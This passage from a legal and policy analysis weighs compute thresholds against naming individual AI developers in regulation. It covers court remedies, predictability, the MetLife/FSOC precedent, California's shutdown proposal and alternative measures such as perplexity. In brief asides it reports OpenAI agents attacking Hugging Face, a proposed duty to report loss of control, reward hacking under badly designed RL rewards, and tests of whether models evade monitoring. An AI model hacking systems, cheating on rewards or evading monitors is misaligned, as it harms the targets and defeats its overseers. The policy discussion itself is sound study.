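If the statute also required developers to report their training runs but lacked a severability clause like the one in SB 53, a court that struck down the cap would ask whether the reporting duties could work without it and whether Congress would have wanted to keep them. The duties would probably survive.

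### Money

Tarn is unlikely to recover the profits it lost under either rule. The APA does not allow damages. The Court of Federal Claims can award compensation when the government breaks a contract or takes property, but a company that may still use its chips for smaller models would struggle to show that the cap had taken them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence claims against the government, but not over officials' policy choices. Suing officials personally seldom works either. In cases such as *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court has almost ruled out constitutional claims for damages against federal officials.

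Money that the government has collected unlawfully is easier to recover than lost revenue. In March 2026, the US Court of International Trade ordered the government to repay certain tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 survey. A developer that paid a penalty under an invalid order might similarly get that money back, but not the revenue it lost by abandoning a model.

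EU law allows damages for a sufficiently serious breach, but awards are small and rare. In 2001 the Commission wrongly blocked a merger between the electrical equipment makers Schneider Electric and Legrand. Schneider sold Legrand and claimed more than €1.6 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice let it recover only some of its costs from taking part in the Commission's second review.

The lack of damages does make it easier to show irreparable harm and get an early injunction, as it did for WuXi AppTec.

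### Is the path easier for named companies?

Tarn's two cases only partly support the common claim. Tarn could challenge the cap earlier, but it had better arguments and more remedies against the order. Most of that advantage came from the APA, and Congress can take it away. If the statute behind the order contained the Export Control Reform Act's exclusion from APA review, Tarn could lose even though the order named and clearly injured it, as Changji Esquel did.

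An American company could still bring the due process and retaliation claims that Anthropic won in California. A foreign developer may have no constitutional rights, so an exclusion can leave it with almost no claims.

Some limits on judicial review hurt named companies more than companies covered by a general rule. In *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), Congress had restricted review of individual decisions about farm workers' applications for legal status. The Supreme Court held that applicants could still challenge the procedures officials used in all cases, such as interviews without competent interpreters. If Congress barred review of "any decision to name a developer", Tarn could not dispute its listing in court, but developers could still challenge a general rule about how to count compute.

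That distinction may be less secure now. One question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) was whether a bar on review in another immigration statute ruled out APA claims. The Court let the administration end temporary protections for many Haitians and Syrians, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026).

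## Predictability and legitimacy: what each design costs

Most developers will plan around a rule rather than challenge it in court. To do that, they need to know in advance whether it covers them, and they need an answer that will last as long as their projects and that no single official can change. Thresholds are much better than lists at showing developers in advance whether they are covered. The two designs differ less in how long the answer lasts and whether one official can change it, both of which depend more on who made the rule than on its design.

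### A fixed number in a growing industry

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates the AI industry's total computing power through 2028 and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It projects 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, the figure in the three state laws (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). A rule written for a handful of companies could therefore cover many more without anyone deciding to expand it. In Europe, the AI Office would have to process a notification for each extra model, and perhaps answer a rebuttal.

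A threshold set as a share of the largest model's training compute would avoid this growth. With a threshold of about a third, the median forecast for the number of models covered stays at about seven a year. A threshold of a tenth would cover about 15 a year, and one of about 3% would cover 21 or 22.

Regulators would like that stability, but developers could no longer work out whether the rule covers them. Suppose Tarn plans a model that will take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest existing model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is set half an order of magnitude lower, at 9.5 × 10^25, the rule covers Tarn. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10^26 and the rule no longer covers Tarn. Tarn cannot calculate the threshold unless its rivals publish their compute, and many keep it secret.

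Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute threshold, because they let developers get the same results with less compute. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every nine months, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 5 × 10^24 by the end of 2028, half the European threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a rare disclosure of compute figures. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on his article. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X. A reply to that post points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable,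 could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

If the state laws count compute the way Anthropic does, most of these models are not frontier models, though some of them advanced the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic could release them in California without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. It probably remains a large frontier developer, since one model above the compute threshold is enough, but the duties attached to each release would not apply to much of what it sells.

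The figures look worse for proposed international agreements. Two of the four compute caps that *How to Catch a GPU* lists are at 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, though the same proposals' lower threshold for licences or monitoring might cover some of them. The strictest proposal caps compute at 10^24 FLOP, limits post-training to 10^23, and starts regulating at 10^22. It would be much harder to outgrow, but it would also cover many more developers.

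### Staying under the line

*Beyond Training* compared the thresholds in force and found that none applies to the compute a model uses while it answers questions. If Tarn stopped training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then ran the model on all its chips for a year, it would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, fourteen times its training compute, and none of it would count. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of this extra computation may require clusters so large that a monitoring regime would already be watching them. But it also warns that much more efficient methods could make training thresholds obsolete, and that governments might then have to restrict AI research itself. Researchers would find it far harder to tell whether such a rule covered an experiment than to count FLOP.

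Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If Tarn fine-tuned its 9 × 10^25 model for a dangerous task, the total would usually stay below 9.1 × 10^25. Distillation can also keep a model under the threshold, at least in Europe.

None of this proves that developers are dodging the thresholds. Anthropic had good reason to use less compute even if no law existed, because compute is expensive. But a judge would have to treat a developer that used less compute to save money the same as one that did so to avoid the law, since the statutes count operations regardless of motive.

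A developer could also misreport a model by honest mistake. If estimates can be wrong by 30%, the margin that the European Commission accepts, this could happen with any model between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP under a 10^26 threshold. For Tarn, that is any run lasting between 22 and 41 days. The state laws do not mention a margin, so a cautious developer in this range would comply even if its estimate fell below the threshold.

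### How long a name lasts

A company can't calculate whether it will be on a list, and lists change quickly. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has grown more than ninefold in a few years. Xiaomi was on an earlier version of the list for four months, WuXi AppTec was on the current one for five, and in February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew an entire list after about an hour. DeepSeek and the other Chinese firms that the administration has kept off the Entity List for diplomatic reasons know that officials have a case against them, but they don't know whether or when they will be listed.

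Thresholds set by presidents and agencies have not lasted much better. Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than fifteen months, and the AI diffusion rule was dropped two days before companies had to comply. A developer that had prepared for either threshold wasted the money it spent because a few officials changed their minds.

A statute does not always protect a company from one official's choices. President Trump's refusal to enforce the Act against TikTok helped TikTok, but a company would be unwise to rely on a promise that the next president could withdraw.

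The thresholds in the California and EU statutes have not changed so far. A developer that needs certainty for several years should therefore prefer a statutory threshold to any other kind of rule, if it can accept the number becoming less relevant over time.

### Generality, reasons and a hearing

Predictability matters mostly to the companies, while legitimacy also matters to everyone who has to trust the government's power over them. A rule is easier to accept, even for those who lose by it, when it applies to everyone alike, the government gives its reasons, and those affected can respond before the government acts.

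The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic defence of general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a government bound by rules announced in advance lets people foresee how it will use its power and plan accordingly. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he added that a true law refers to no particular person, because legislators should not know whom it will affect. Without that knowledge, they can't easily use a law to punish a critic or help a friend. Pete Hegseth could not have used a compute threshold to punish Anthropic without also restricting its competitors.

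A list of regulated companies would meet most of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's requirements for law if officials drew it up under published standards and followed it faithfully. His work therefore gives less support to thresholds than it first appears to. Fuller illustrated the requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with an imaginary king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. For example, Rex decides disputes without any rules, keeps his rules secret, changes them too often and ignores them in his own judgments. Fuller did not think that a law must avoid proper names to work as law, and he regarded that as a separate question of fairness.

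When officials keep a standard secret, the public cannot judge whether they apply it evenly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 and decided not to publish it. Officials may have good security reasons, since a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for.

Critics of thresholds reply that a numerical threshold can single out particular companies without naming them. Hayek himself cited the German customs tariff of 1902, which set a special duty for brown or dappled cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. The description fitted Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland. Legislators who combine thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue also know roughly which companies they will cover.

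Naming the targeted companies openly at least gives them procedural rights. A company that officials have named can demand reasons and sometimes a hearing, while a company covered by a threshold tailored to reach it has no right to either. Some argue that if the legislature is really targeting five companies, it should say so and let them respond.

This is a strong objection to a threshold that no one else can ever meet. No Danish farmer could have met the German description, because Denmark has no land that high. But a newcomer with enough money can cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and if Kumar and Manning are right, many will within a few years. The companies it covers in 2026 are therefore not a fixed list. A revenue test that restarts each year is also open to newcomers, though fewer companies will ever meet it.

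Decisions about single companies or models can still come with reasons and a chance to reply. The European Commission provides both when it rejects a rebuttal, whereas Entity List additions come with only a short reason.

### The case for naming

The best defence of naming companies is that officials can act quickly and target only the company that concerns them. Suppose a small laboratory fine-tunes an openly published model on data about dangerous viruses, using 10^23 FLOP. No threshold now in force covers this work. Lawmakers could lower the general threshold to 10^23 to catch it, but that would burden many harmless projects and might take a year. An official with the power to name the laboratory could act the same day without affecting anyone else. An official can also weigh facts that can't be reduced to a number, such as who owns a company, how well it guards its models and whether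 it has lied to regulators before.

Naming companies can be accurate and fast, but not always both. It is accurate only if the official has the facts right, and the Pentagon got them wrong with WuXi and Anthropic. Hearing from the company first would prevent many such errors, but waiting for a reply would slow officials down.

Naming one company can also affect others that deal with it, as it did Alibaba's lobbyists and the military contractors that used Claude. A list can also be too narrow, since a listed company can move its business into a subsidiary with another name. The Commerce Department's suspended affiliates rule addresses this by adding an ownership threshold to the list, covering any firm that listed companies own by half or more.

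### Banks by size, insurers by name

The United States has used both designs at the same time in finance. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act put every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter Federal Reserve supervision. For insurers and other financial companies, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. The council could place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Doing so required a two-thirds vote that included the secretary's.

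The council looked closely at a company only if the company had $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other tests, such as $20 billion in debt. The council then had to give the company notice, a chance to be heard, written reasons and a yearly review, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Many people would like a similar system for AI, in which officials open an inquiry when a threshold is crossed and then make the decision themselves.

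The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife had been in the last stage of review since July 2013, so the decision took 17 months. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled its designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found three faults:

- The council's own guidance called for it to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had simply assumed that MetLife was in distress, and denied that it had changed its approach.
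- It had not properly estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause to other firms.
- It had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The government appealed, but in 2018 it agreed with MetLife to drop the case.

A bank with $51 billion in assets could have made none of these arguments, because the statute applied to it however safe it was. A bank could instead try to stay below the threshold, as New York Community Bancorp did for years by keeping its assets just under $50 billion. Lawmakers fear the same behaviour from AI developers, who have much more freedom to change their training methods than banks have to shrink their balance sheets.

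Neither design lasted long. The longest company designation, Prudential's, lasted five years. GE Capital got out of its designation by selling most of its business, and the council released AIG and Prudential. The $50 billion threshold lasted eight years, until Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 and let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets and had lobbied for a higher threshold, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the collapse partly to the lighter rules.

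The MetLife ruling is a good reason to publish criteria for naming AI developers. If the Commerce Department promised to consider how likely a developer's models are to cause harm before naming it, and then named Tarn after simply assuming they would, Tarn could win in court on that ground alone. But the council's process took 17 months, and one that thorough could finish after the AI model it concerned was out of date. The council also had an easier task than the department would, because banks and insurers already reported their assets and debts in a standard form.

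### California's plan to combine the two

California may soon pair its threshold with orders against single companies. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state published "next steps" on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the plan, large developers would have to meet minimum standards, and state-licensed independent verifiers would check their compliance. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and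 lift the order once it had passed.

The legislature has not acted on these recommendations, but they show that a stable threshold does not guarantee stable duties. Tarn may know for years that it is a large frontier developer without knowing what that will require of it. Whether Tarn is covered could also change, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to make.

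The shutdown power is a designation, and an emergency would be a much better reason for haste than the Pentagon had in *Hesai*. A court would closely examine whether the emergency was real. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin expects companies to challenge the shutdown power under the Due Process Clause, and to challenge other parts of the plan as burdens on speech or as regulation beyond the state's borders.

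He also reports that California could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Such a limit would be predictable only if the law defined AI research in a way that companies could not get around by relabelling their work. It would also let large companies use more compute for this research than small ones. If the limit were 25%, Tarn could use 10,000 of its 40,000 chips, and a rival with 200,000 chips could use 50,000.

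The plan would also widen reporting. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threshold was probably not to blame, since OpenAI is one of the developers the state laws were written for, but a threshold that picks out the right company can still attach the wrong duties to it. Wiblin describes a new duty to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, which suggests a gap in the definition of an incident.

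### Measuring something other than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, would regulate companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI. Anthropic's figures strengthen the case for the proposal. A company that learns to train good models with less compute can fall below a compute threshold, but it will probably spend the savings on more research, so a spending test would still cover it. Accountants also already audit company spending, while nobody routinely audits FLOP.

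The spending test would still leave some cases unclear. Suppose Tarn spends $900 million on research and another $300 million on chips that serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. If a third of the chip spending counts as research, Tarn's research spending is exactly $1 billion. The test would also miss the small laboratory with the virus data. It makes sense for duties that concern how a company is run, such as security and internal controls, but not as the only safeguard.

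The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. These traits are more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and better algorithms do not make them obsolete. But a developer may not know that a model has a trait until training is well under way. GPT-3, for example, became good at arithmetic suddenly. *Reason* magazine, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the bill would reach existing systems. Courts demand more clarity from criminal laws than from civil ones, so a loosely worded trait would be much easier to attack as vague than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

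OpenAI has suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that follow. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model that typically gives the right token a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company would promise not to go past a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, as Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

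Perplexity has an important advantage over compute because it measures the result of training. If better algorithms let Tarn build the same model with a tenth of the FLOP, neither the model's perplexity nor its position under the limit would change. An employee of the evaluator METR makes a similar point in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which also collects objections.

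Kaplan mainly objects that the measure covers only pre-training and misses reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The figures in IT之家's report on his article show how much this omission matters. Lower loss means better prediction. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives more capable models higher scores.

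| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on that loss would have reflected almost none of the progress in those years. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, and fears that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

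A loss threshold would also be hard for a judge to apply. Developers test their models on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. A law would need one official test text. Developers could train on that text if the government published it, but Tarn could not measure its own model if the government kept it secret. The government could run the test itself and tell Tarn the score, but then Tarn would learn whether the rule covered its model only after paying to train it.

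Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a pause before a new model helps build its successor. Together these should track danger much better than any single number, but they leave more discretion to the people who apply them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If such standards became law, a company would need a written decision it could challenge, much as it would after a designation.

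### Promises from six companies

The US government has meanwhile avoided most of these questions by using a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments with AI companies. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

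The arrangement names the companies it covers, but they have little to challenge in court. Each agreed to it, so a judge would probably find that any harm was self-inflicted, and a voluntary standard is not normally a final agency action. Rivals and safety groups would have an even harder time getting into court. The arrangement is quick to set up and gave the companies a say, but it doesn't specify when a seventh company will be expected to join.

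The accord could become reviewable if officials started to enforce it by other means. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court held that this informal pressure was unconstitutional censorship. If the Pentagon stopped buying from an AI developer because the developer had refused to sign the accord, the developer could challenge that decision. It would have a First Amendment claim if officials were punishing it for criticising the accord, and it could argue under the APA that no statute made signing a condition of sale. A company that signed and then regretted it would have a weaker case. It could probably withdraw from the accord without breaking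 any law, but if it falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception.
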